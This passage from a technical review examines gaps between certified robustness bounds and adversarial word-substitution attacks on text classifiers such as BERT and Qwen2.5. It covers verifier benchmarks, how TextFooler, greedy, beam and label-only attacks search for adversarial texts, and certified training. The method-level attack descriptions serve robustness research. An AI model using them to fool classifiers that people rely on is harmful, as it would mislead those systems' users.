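| R-U-A-Robot, cubes of half-width 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot, boxes around word-level changes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| R-U-A-Robot, one box for the class | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00% | not reported | 50.91% |
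| Medical, cubes of half-width 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes around Polyjuice rephrasings | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical, one box for the class | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00% | not reported | 37.13% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. On the Medical dataset, they contain only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Reporting only the 97.86 per cent verification rate would make this look like an excellent result.

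Boxes around altered sentences do better than cubes on both measures. On R-U-A-Robot, the boxes have only slightly more volume than the larger cubes, but Marabou verifies more than six times as many boxes as cubes, and the boxes contain more of the new sentences, so shape must matter as well as size. On the Medical dataset, the boxes have 200 times the average volume of the cubes, which in 30 dimensions requires sides only about 19 per cent longer.

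The choice of verifier also greatly affects the share of regions verified. Casadio and colleagues compared several verifiers on one Medical classifier trained to resist attacks inside the Polyjuice boxes. α,β-CROWN verified 88.41 per cent of the boxes, Marabou 82.24 per cent and ERAN 57.36 per cent. ERAN's bounds were therefore too loose for at least 31 per cent of the boxes. Another relaxation-based verifier, CORA, verified only 29.10 per cent with boxes but 55.73 per cent with zonotopes, whose slanted sides can follow the sentences more closely.

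### How new are the new sentences?

The 47.67 per cent is the share of new sentences that fall inside any of the boxes, although Casadio and colleagues describe it as the share inside verified boxes. Marabou had verified only 11.69 per cent of the boxes, so the share of new sentences covered by certificates is probably much lower.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined up to 16 altered versions of each query, made with typing errors, word-level changes and Vicuna's rephrasings. With robust training, Marabou verified 70.61 per cent of the Medical boxes, and 70.05 per cent of the altered sentences lay inside boxes. The second figure appears to count only sentences inside verified boxes.

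These two numbers are suspiciously close. They would agree if the sentences counted were the ones Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes, since every verified box contains its own sentences. Casadio and colleagues also repeated the experiment with only the 96.2 per cent of altered sentences whose vectors were close enough to the original's. Marabou then verified 73.47 per cent of the boxes. Multiplying the two percentages gives 70.7 per cent, almost the same as the reported 70.6 per cent of sentences inside verified boxes. If this reading is right, the experiment provides very little evidence about paraphrases that weren't used to build the boxes.

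A box built around known paraphrases can be almost entirely empty and still miss most new ones. Suppose a box encloses 17 vectors, and a new paraphrase comes from the same distribution. In any one coordinate, the new vector has a 16 in 18 chance of lying between the lowest and highest of the 17 values. If the 30 coordinates are independent, the chance that it lies inside the box is (16/18)³⁰, or about 3 per cent. The true chance may be much higher, because real coordinates may be correlated and random typing errors often produce nearly identical vectors.

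The automatic paraphrases don't always preserve the original meaning. Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!". Two human annotators rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One judged that 20 per cent of Vicuna's rephrasings of R-U-A-Robot queries should no longer carry the original label, and the other judged that 24 per cent shouldn't, although they often disagreed about individual sentences. If a box includes such a sentence, the classifier can be certified on that box only if it mislabels the sentence.

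Sentences from the other class can also fall inside a verified box. "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?", fell into a box of questions about whether the other speaker is a robot. Casadio and colleagues found at most three such boxes out of 3,400 on R-U-A-Robot and none on the Medical dataset. In the experiment with three such boxes, only about 740 of the 3,400 had been verified, so the rate among verified boxes was about 0.4 per cent. This is still low, but the test used only altered versions of sentences already in the dataset.

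The encoder affects the results as much as the verifier does. When Casadio and colleagues replaced the 22-million-parameter encoder with a GPT-based one of 1.3 billion parameters, the share of Medical boxes that Marabou verified fell from 70.61 to 20.19 per cent. The queries and the method of building the boxes were the same.

### Verifiers that settle every box

The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 verification competition comes from this pipeline. Its two classifiers, one for R-U-A-Robot and one for the Medical dataset, take fixed Sentence-BERT vectors as inputs. In each of the benchmark's 1,080 tasks, a verifier must determine whether the classifier correctly labels every point in the box around a query and its altered versions. The table shows some of the results Ladner and colleagues report. A task is refuted when the verifier finds a point in the box that the classifier mislabels.

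| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 183 |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 356 |

The two best verifiers settled every task within the time limit, so loose bounds are no longer an obstacle here, and 38.7 per cent is the exact share of boxes that are safe. The same classifiers look much less robust with a weaker verifier. ACT proved only a third of the safe boxes to be safe, although it refuted 88 per cent of the unsafe ones.

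Results for the two datasets probably differ a lot, but Ladner and colleagues don't report them separately. In the similar experiment by Casadio and colleagues, Marabou verified 15.92 per cent of the R-U-A-Robot boxes and 70.61 per cent of the Medical ones.

Empty space may not explain all of the other 61.3 per cent, because some of these boxes may contain real sentences that the classifier gets wrong. Casadio and colleagues' comparable classifiers missed about 5 per cent of the altered positive queries in the test sets. If such errors were scattered at random, a box built from 17 sentences would have a 58 per cent chance of containing at least one. The true figure should be lower, because errors probably cluster on difficult queries and the classifiers may do better on the training queries behind the boxes. Running the classifiers on the roughly 18,000 sentences behind the 1,080 boxes would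 show how many boxes were built from at least one misclassified sentence, and would take far less computing than the verification did.

### Does it matter that a region contains non-words?

When a proof succeeds, empty space in the region is harmless, because a sound proof covers every text inside the region regardless of what else is there. The extra space can even be useful, since a box around the listed substitutes may contain an unlisted synonym, which the certificate then covers too.

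In the example with "good" and its three substitutes, a verifier that cannot certify the full box could still certify a smaller one, shrunk towards "good". The margin at the lower right corner stays positive only if the box is less than 37.5 per cent of its original size. At that size, it contains none of the substitutes, so the certificate covers no actual substitution. The hull could grow to almost 1.5 times its original size before the margin reached zero. Even with an exact verifier and a linear classifier, using the box instead of the hull therefore reduces the scale that can be certified by a factor of four.

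A sound proof also covers only texts inside the region. On R-U-A-Robot, about 52 per cent of the new sentences lay outside the boxes built from word-level changes, and on the Medical dataset about 71 per cent lay outside the Polyjuice boxes. These sentences came from the same kinds of software that produced the boxes, though many contained other kinds of change. Questions that people phrase in their own words would probably fall outside more often.

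Casadio and colleagues suggest using a verified classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot. Checking whether a new query lies inside a verified box takes only one comparison per side, but by then the classifier can simply label the query. The certificate is most useful earlier, as a guarantee about queries that nobody has typed yet, so its value depends on how many of those queries will fall inside the boxes.

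## How far do attacks overshoot the nearest adversarial text?

An attack widens the measured gap when it returns an adversarial text that isn't the closest one. This needn't happen when only a single word changes, since Shi and colleagues could try the whole vocabulary at each position. When several words may change, an attack tests only a small fraction of the permitted texts, so the distance it reports depends on how it searches. Nearly all the evidence on this is given in changed words, so "distance" below means the number of changed words unless a norm is named.

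### Why attacks take shortcuts

A text with n replaceable words and k substitutes for each has (k + 1)ⁿ versions, including the original. For 25 words with 20 substitutes each, that is about 10³³. But a search for the nearest adversarial text can start with the versions that change the fewest words, and there are relatively few of these. There are 500 versions with one changed word, 120,000 with two, 18.4 million with three and about 2 billion with four.

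*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding the most damaging set of at most m replacements is NP-hard in general, even for some classifiers with a convex score function. Practical attacks are therefore not guaranteed to find it.

Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most, and repeats until the label changes. Beam search does the same but keeps several partly altered texts at each step. Both become slow on long texts because the number of model runs grows with the square of the length.

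Importance ranking takes much less computation. TextFooler, probably the best-known attack of this kind, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the confidence falls. It then goes down the list once, replacing each word with its most damaging substitute.

Genetic search, which *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced for this purpose, combines pairs of promising texts in each round and replaces one more word in each result. Particle swarm optimisation mixes each text in a population with its own best earlier version and the population's best text so far. La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which changes one more word at each level of its tree, and they say the resulting upper bound may be loose.

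Gradient-guided search uses the model's internals. Its simplest version treats the score as linear around the original text and picks the replacements that look best under this approximation. But substitutes can lie far from the original word in embedding space, where the approximation is poor. Lei and colleagues use the gradient only to choose five promising words, then run the model on combinations of substitutes for those words.

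Most of these attacks stop at the first text that changes the label. They search for edits that greatly reduce the classifier's confidence, and if they change few words, that is a side effect.

### Two ways to overshoot

Suppose a text has a margin of 3 and four replaceable words, whose effects simply add up.

| Word | Drop in margin if deleted | Drop with the best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 |
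| B | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Importance ranking starts with A and B, which affect the model's output but have substitutes that do little to change it. Changing A, B and C gives a total drop of 2.9, which is not enough, so the attack has to change all four words. Greedy search compares the effects of the substitutes, picks C and D, and needs only two changes. When the effects of substitutions add up, greedy search always finds the smallest number of changes.

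The ranking attack's mistake could also be repaired by putting the original words back one at a time. Restoring A and B leaves a drop of 3.7, which is still enough. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces words until the text is farther from the original than the attack's budget allows, then restores the original words whose replacements contribute least.

Restoring words doesn't help if the effects of the replacements interact. For example, suppose a text has a margin of 3.5 and six words with one substitute each. Replacing any of the first four words lowers the margin by 1. Replacing the fifth or sixth alone lowers it by 0.5, but replacing both lowers it by 4. Greedy search replaces the first four words and stops with a drop of 4. It can't restore any of them, because the other three lower the margin by only 3. Replacing only the fifth and sixth words would have been enough. A beam search that keeps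 eight texts at each step would find this pair, since it can keep all six one-word changes. In a longer text, it might miss the pair too if more than eight single replacements each lowered the margin by more than 0.5.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search fails in the last example because the sixth replacement is worth more after the fifth than before it. If replacements never gain value as others are added, a property called submodularity, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest gain possible with the same number of replacements.

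Lei and colleagues proved this property for two kinds of text classifier. The first is a convolutional network without dropout or softmax, with non-overlapping windows and non-negative output weights, provided that the attacker uses only replacements that raise every filter's response. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a suitable activation function. These restrictions are severe, and the LSTM they attack in the same paper has 512 hidden units.

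The guarantee also applies to the gain from a fixed number of changes, whereas the nearest adversarial text is the one that reaches a fixed gain with the fewest changes. The standard proof still gives a limit on overshoot. Suppose the best three replacements lower the margin by 11 per cent more than is needed to change the label. Greedy search may fail to change the label with three replacements, but it must succeed within six. So even with a submodular classifier, greedy search may use twice as many replacements as necessary in this case.

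With two labels, greedy search can overshoot the nearest adversarial text only if its result changes three or more words. Its first round tries every one-word change, so it finds an adversarial text at distance 1 whenever the substitution sets contain one. If the first round fails and the second succeeds, the nearest adversarial text is therefore at distance exactly 2.

### Enumerating outwards

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, replaced the shortcut with exhaustive search for as long as the computation allows. Their method first uses a standard language-processing library to exclude words classed as meaningless, then lists 20 or 50 near neighbours for each remaining word in a counter-fitted embedding. It runs the model on every version with one changed word, then every version with two, and so on, processing many versions at once on a graphics card. The number of changed words at which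 the label first changes is the exact distance, because every version with fewer changes has already been checked and kept its label.

If a layer contains no label change, the method raises the lower bound and runs a quick search for an upper bound. The search ranks the layer's combinations by how much they reduce confidence and applies the best ones cumulatively until the label changes. It then tests restoring each original word, and restores as many as it can without losing the label change. Both bounds remain valid if the program is stopped early.

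For one Yelp sentence and a convolutional classifier, the lower and upper bounds after the first layer were 1 and 9. No single replacement changed the label, and the quick search had found an adversarial text with nine changes. After the third layer, both bounds were 3. The quick search's text was therefore three times as far away as the nearest adversarial text, which accounts for half of the original ninefold gap on a logarithmic scale. The other half came from the unfinished enumeration and from how the bounds are counted, since a proof that two changes are safe and an attack with three together establish that the minimum is three.

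The method converged by the second layer of its search on over 850 of the almost 900 sentences that BERT classified correctly. It converges on a sentence when it finds a label change, so more than nine in ten of these sentences were at most two replacements away from an error.

The result depends heavily on the word lists. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* found that, when each word had only about five substitutes, BERT withstood every four-word change on nearly a third of short film-review sentences. Sun and Ruan's lists are 4 to 10 times as long, and longer lists bring in worse synonyms. Their proofs still don't cover the words they set aside, or good synonyms that rank too low to make the lists.

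### Why 15.55 against 4.50 misleads

Sun and Ruan also compared their upper bound after the first layer with six existing attacks. The table gives the average number of changed words in successful attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler | Lowest average among the six attacks | Sun and Ruan's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 3.15 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| IMDB | 15.55 | 4.87 | 4.50 |
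| Yelp | 9.59 | 6.10 | 4.12 |
| AG News | 8.82 | 5.96 | 3.67 |

On IMDB, TextFooler appears to change three and a half times as many words as necessary. Particle swarm optimisation changes an average of 4.87 words there, so most of the excess is specific to TextFooler. The excess also depends on the model. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, TextFooler changes an average of 3.70 words, while the upper bound averages 2.12.

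The attacks chose from different sets of words. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from a language model, the particle swarm attack takes them from a dictionary of word meanings, and TextBugger misspells words. An attack with a more permissive list of candidates can find a closer text even if its search is no better. Each average also covers a different set of texts because it includes only the attack's successes, which makes an attack that fails on all the difficult texts look better than it is.

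Text length may matter most. Sun and Ruan cut IMDB reviews to 50 words for their own method. TextBugger's changes per IMDB text average 18.23, with a standard deviation of 23.64. If every text had at most 50 words, the standard deviation could not exceed about 23.4 with that average, so TextBugger must have attacked some longer texts. TextFooler ran in the same software and probably did too. A full IMDB review averages about 230 words. If TextFooler attacked full reviews, its 15.55 changes are about 7 per cent of the text, compared with at least 9 per cent for the 4.50 changes of Sun and Ruan's method. The IMDB comparison is therefore not evidence that TextFooler overshoots threefold.

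### The same word lists for every search

A fair comparison holds the permitted changes fixed and varies only the search. Yoo, Morris and colleagues did this in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) for several searches and three sources of substitutes. They measured the share of changed words only on texts where every search succeeded, which removes the bias from difficult texts. The table shows their results for BERT with substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding. The number of model runs is the average per successful attack.

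| Search | Success on Yelp | Model runs on Yelp | Words changed on Yelp | Words changed on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% | 7.22% |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% | 7.25% |
| Genetic search | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% | 8.18% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% | 8.71% |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% | 9.62% |
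| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.18% | 10.1% |

On Yelp, ranking by deletion changes 2.1 times as many words as beam search. The ratio is the same with each of the other two sources of substitutes, though it falls to about 1.5 for an LSTM with the embedding list. On the short MR sentences, the ratio is 1.3. Beam search may also overshoot, so these ratios are minimum estimates of how far the ranking attack overshoots the nearest adversarial text.

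The particle swarm attack succeeds on the most Yelp reviews, but where it and beam search both succeed, it changes about twice as many words. It searches widely, and nothing in the search favors small changes. Researchers usually choose the attack with the highest success rate, which may lead them to overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial text.

Beam search barely improves on greedy search for MR, changing 7.22 per cent of words instead of 7.25. An MR sentence has about 18 words, so 7 per cent is between one and two words, and greedy results are exact in that range anyway. On Yelp, beam search makes about 6 per cent fewer changes than greedy search. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on Transformers may be approximately submodular, which would also explain why greedy search does so well. But a beam of eight is still narrow, and only enumeration on long reviews could show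 how much both searches miss.

For single-character edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues had an exact answer, and their attack rarely missed an adversarial text at distance 1. Together with the MR results, this suggests that overshoot is mainly a problem with long texts and multiple changes.

Attacks also sometimes find no adversarial text when one exists. With the same permitted changes, the particle swarm's success rate on the Yelp reviews is 13.5 percentage points higher than deletion ranking's. Accuracy measured under deletion ranking therefore overstates robust accuracy on the attacked reviews by at least 13.5 points.

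Lei and colleagues found even larger differences when they gave three searches the same word lists. Against a convolutional spam filter, with at most 5 per cent of words changed, the gradient approximation alone succeeded on 0.86 per cent of emails, greedy search on 5.1 per cent and their gradient-guided search on 12.9 per cent. The classifier ran with 5 per cent dropout during the attack, which made its output slightly random. Greedy search compares one replacement at a time, so it could easily have selected replacements that only appeared to help because of this noise. The result may therefore not carry over to an ordinary classifier.

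An overshoot in the number of changed words is smaller when measured in embedding space, at least in some norms. If every replacement moves its word vector by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance between the joined word vectors of the two texts grows with the square root of the number of changes. The 2.1-fold overshoot on Yelp would then still be 2.1-fold in ℓ1, but about 1.5-fold in ℓ2, and it would disappear in ℓ∞.

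Attacks can also overshoot in embedding space, which word counts don't measure. An attack that picks the most damaging substitute may pass over a closer one that also changes the label, as in the toy classifier. In the comparisons by Yoo and colleagues and by Sun and Ruan, both substitutes count as equally distant.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks assume that the attacker sees only the predicted label. Without confidence scores, many of them start from a heavily altered text that the classifier already mislabels and work back towards the original. Unlike TextFooler, they are therefore designed to reduce the distance from the original.

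*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that keep the prediction the same when other words are randomly blanked out. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the search first selects "great" and then adds "character". The attack replaces the selected words with near neighbours from a counter-fitted embedding.

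With 100 model runs per text, *PivotAttack* broke 93.5 per cent of Yahoo texts for Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model not trained for the task, and changed 1.1 per cent of the words on average. TextHacker, an older attack, broke 93.1 per cent but changed 4.0 per cent of the words. Both attacks succeeded on almost every text, so their averages cover nearly the same texts and allow a clean comparison of distance, which is rare. On average, TextHacker's adversarial texts were more than three times as far from the originals as *PivotAttack*'s.

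The same budget is far too small against BERT on Yelp, where *PivotAttack* succeeded on 9.7 per cent of reviews. This leaves the other 90 per cent with no attack distance, although searches with larger budgets or looser limits succeed on many more reviews.

Different attacks also fail on different texts. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) ran three label-only attacks one after another within a shared limit of 1,000 model runs, with at most 10 per cent of words changed. On SST-2, a two-label version of the Stanford film-review data, the chain found adversarial versions of 52.3 per cent of the texts that a small convolutional classifier had labelled correctly, while the best single attack found them for 36.5 per cent. The best single attack therefore missed an adversarial version within the limits for at least 15.8 per cent of the texts.

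That is the chain's best case. On the same dataset, it beat the best single attack by 4.5 points against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and by 1 point against DistilBERT. Part of the lead may also come from a wider choice of words, because one of the three attacks takes its substitutes from a language model.

Under the limit of 10 per cent, a sentence with fewer than ten words can't be attacked at all, and one with 10 to 19 words allows only one change. With 50 substitutes per word, trying every one-word change in a 19-word sentence takes 950 model runs, which fits the budget. Enumeration would give the exact answer for all these sentences and show how many of the remaining failed attacks are due to real robustness. Chen, Xiao and Liang don't include enumeration among their baselines.

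*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) identifies unnecessary word changes as a weakness of greedy attacks. Its beam search collects several adversarial texts and chooses the one with the highest automatic similarity score, which may not be the one with the fewest changes. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to preserve the meaning, but also reporting the text with the fewest changes would help measure the gap between certified bounds and the nearest known attack.

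### Adversarial texts that change the meaning

All of this makes attack distances too large, but counting an altered text as adversarial when its meaning has changed can make them too small. The model may be right to give such a text a different label, in which case the text shouldn't count as adversarial.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative, and most readers would also judge the new text negative.

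Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. The genetic attack's creators had reported that people found its texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that similarity is the wrong thing to ask about, because two sentences that differ in a couple of words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning.

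They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. Each substitute had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word in a counter-fitted embedding. The whole text had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original by a sentence encoder and pass a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on IMDB, from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp and from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent on MR.

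A better search recovers very little of this loss. When Morris and colleagues ran genetic search under the strict filters on MR, the attack's success rate rose only from 10.6 to 12.0 per cent, with 160 times as many model runs. Removing the word filter while keeping the other two had a far larger effect, bringing the success rate on IMDB back to 87.1 per cent.

The strict filters probably also reject some good paraphrases, because a similarity threshold is a crude test of meaning. The true share of reviews with a valid adversarial version could therefore be well above 13.9 per cent. Still, a careful reader would reject many of the texts used to measure the usual attack distances. Without those texts, the nearest adversarial text is farther away or doesn't exist, so the real gap between certificate and attack is wider than the reported one.

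The average distance of successful attacks does not show how far attacks overshoot the nearest adversarial text. On MR, TextFooler changed an average of 18.9 per cent of words with its original filters and 11.1 per cent with the strict ones. The strict filters only remove candidates, so they cannot bring the nearest adversarial text closer. The average fell because the attack now succeeds only on the most fragile sentences, which need few changes.

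Recent attacks and exact methods also produce sentences that nobody would write. *OASIS* accepted a sentence that begins "coldly are now two signs", although its filter requires a similarity of at least 0.9. Sun and Ruan's method gives an exact count of one changed word for a news item, but the change turns "respiratory symptoms sideline you" into "respiratory symptoms teammates you". The classifier then moved the item from science to sport.

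Stricter word lists would also make exact search easier. If each of 25 words had two good substitutes instead of 20 mediocre ones, a text would have about 1.9 million versions with up to five changes. That is about a tenth of the 18.4 million versions with exactly three changes under the longer lists, so the computation that now allows exact search up to two or three changes could extend it to five.

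## Does training a model to be verified close the gap?

Researchers can also change the model while keeping the verifier and the attack fixed. In certified training, a model learns from its worst-case bounds as well as its ordinary errors. For one classifier of IMDB reviews, this left a gap of only 0.8 percentage points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. But training changes both how robust a model is and how tightly a verifier can bound that robustness, and most published comparisons don't separate the two effects. The small gap therefore doesn't show that loose bounds cause most of the gap on ordinary models, even though the attack and the permitted words stayed the same.

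### Tighter bounds with the same boundary

The toy classifier shows how the gap can shrink without any gain in robustness. Its margin was 2 + relu(x + 1) − 2·relu(x), and interval arithmetic certified a radius of 1 because it missed the cancellation between the two relu terms. Now consider a classifier with the margin

m(x) = 3 − relu(x)

To the right of the input, the two margins are identical. The boundary is still at 3, the nearest harmful word is still at 5, and the attack still returns the word at 7. But the new formula has only one uncertain term, so the interval lower bound is 3 − ε, which is exact, and the certified radius rises to 3. The certificate now covers three sevenths of the attack distance instead of one seventh. The rest of the gap comes from the empty space between 3 and 5, and from the attack returning the word at 7 instead of the one at 5.

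Training a network to be verified can tighten its certified bound by making the network rely less on large terms that cancel. It can also move the decision boundary farther from the input. Either change lowers the training loss.

### The training loss

For each training text, interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound on every class score. Huang and colleagues combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the other classes. No permitted text can produce a worse combination of scores, so the loss computed from this one is an upper bound on the loss of every permitted text, though there may be no permitted text that reaches it.

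The total loss mixes this bound with the ordinary loss:

total = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × worst-case loss

With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. Suppose a text has a margin of 1.5, but the intervals allow a margin as low as −2. The ordinary loss is 0.20 and the worst-case loss is 2.13. With λ = 0.75, the worst-case loss gets a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss 0.25, so the total is 1.65. The total would be the same whether a permitted text reaches −2 or the intervals are too wide.

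Training usually starts with λ = 0. Huang and colleagues raise it steadily to 0.75, while Jia and colleagues raise it to 0.8 for IMDB and 0.5 for a second dataset. Jia and colleagues also start with each word's box shrunk towards the original word, then grow it to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy on their development data from 72.5 to 67.6 per cent for a convolutional network and from 68.8 to 46.6 per cent for a simpler model that averages word vectors. Keeping λ constant, however, gave slightly better results than raising it gradually.

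### Less vulnerable or easier to certify?

In the second dataset, SNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change words only in the second sentence. Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each training text. Each cell gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

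| Task and model | Ordinary | Augmented | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

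Certified training leaves gaps of 0.8 to 2.3 points. On IMDB, however, the gap was already small for the ordinary models because the attack succeeded on nearly every example. The ordinary convolutional network's robust accuracy is at most 7.9 per cent, so loose bounds explain at most 7.8 points there. The certified network's robust accuracy is at least 74.2 per cent, so most of the improvement is a real gain in robustness of at least 66.3 points.

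Augmentation widened the gap in every row. The attention model trained with augmentation and the one given certified training differ by only 2.9 points in accuracy under attack, but by 71 points in certified accuracy. Either the bounds on the augmented model are extremely loose, or it has many weaknesses that the attack missed. Jia and colleagues couldn't tell which, because there were too many permitted texts to enumerate.

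Certified training also changed how the model failed. The genetic attack either succeeded against the certified convolutional network by changing a couple of words or failed. The certified model had been more than 70 per cent confident in the original text's label in only 14 per cent of the successful attacks, compared with 92 per cent for the ordinary model.

Part of the improvement came from a learned layer that rearranges the word vectors. When Jia and colleagues removed this layer, or drew the boxes before applying it, they couldn't get a convolutional network above 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development data. With certified training, the layer made the boxes narrower for 78.2 per cent of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5 per cent under ordinary training. Certified training therefore also reduced the empty space inside the boxes by moving the vectors of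 the permitted words, without changing which words were permitted.

### What exhaustive checking found

Huang and colleagues allowed so few changes that they could test every permitted version of each text. They trained shallow convolutional networks on SST and AG News, with at most three changes per text during training. The tests below allow up to three synonym swaps or three typos on SST, but only two typos on AG News, because checking every version with three would take too long. Each text had at most 5,136 versions in the synonym test, but up to 1.4 million in the SST typo test.

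The comparison also includes adversarial training, which attacks the model at every training step and adds the resulting examples to the training data. Both training and testing used HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and exact robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary | Augmented | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
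| SST, synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News, typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

On SST with typos, the adversarially trained model looks slightly more robust than the certified one under the HotFlip attack, but an exhaustive check puts its robust accuracy 47 points below the certified model's. HotFlip missed an adversarial version of 49.1 per cent of the test texts for the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training had mostly made the model resistant to HotFlip, and a better certificate could not have closed that part of the gap. For the certified model, HotFlip and the exhaustive check agree to within 0.1 points.

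Missed attacks hardly mattered in the single-edit tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, but HotFlip can miss even a single typo. Replacing "seen" with "sern" changed the prediction for one SST sentence from negative to positive, and only the exhaustive check found it.

Huang and colleagues show certified accuracy only as curves, but they report that interval bounds failed on most examples unless the model had certified training. The synonym model with ordinary training is truly robust on 69.8 per cent of texts, so if the bounds certify fewer than half, failed proofs account for more than 19.8 points of the gap, while missed attacks account for only 1.5. With certified training, the bounds on the AG News model came very close to its exact robust accuracy.

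A proof can fail because the interval arithmetic is loose or because the region contains points that match no word but change the model's prediction. Huang and colleagues tried to shrink the region by switching to a counter-fitted embedding, where synonyms lie closer together. For an ordinary model and one synonym swap, this increased the number of examples that interval bounds could certify by up to 33.2 per cent. A smaller region contains less empty space between words and also produces narrower intervals, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

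### The first certified Transformers

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) present software that derives linear bounds for almost any network, much as standard libraries derive gradients. They used it to train a one-layer Transformer and an LSTM on SST-2, with up to six words replaced by synonyms.

For the ordinary Transformer, intervals certified 0.6 per cent of the test texts and linear bounds certified 38.7 per cent. The weights are identical, so the interval method's failure accounts for at least 38.1 points of the gap. The linear method bounds the network more tightly, and its last step also minimises over the actual substitutes while tracking how many words have changed, which avoids some of the space in a box that contains no substitutes.

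After certified training, the Transformer had a clean accuracy of 78.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 77.4 per cent, averaged over five runs. Xu and colleagues report no attack, but accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is at most 1.1 points. By the same reasoning, the LSTM's gap is at most 2.8 points.

The Transformer's certified accuracy is 77.4 per cent whether the attacker may replace one word or six. For nearly every text it classifies correctly, the listed substitutions can't change the label even in combination. The training was meant to produce this result, but it also suggests that the model has become nearly insensitive to the differences between listed words.

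### Growth bounds and "certified" scores

Two more recent methods penalise sensitivity directly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a growth bound matrix (GBM). Its entry Mᵢⱼ is a limit on how steeply output i can change with input coordinate j, anywhere in the input space. If each coordinate moves by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

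Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ|

Training adds the sum of all entries to the loss. For a convolutional network on IMDB, this reduced the sum from 10,475 to 4,010.

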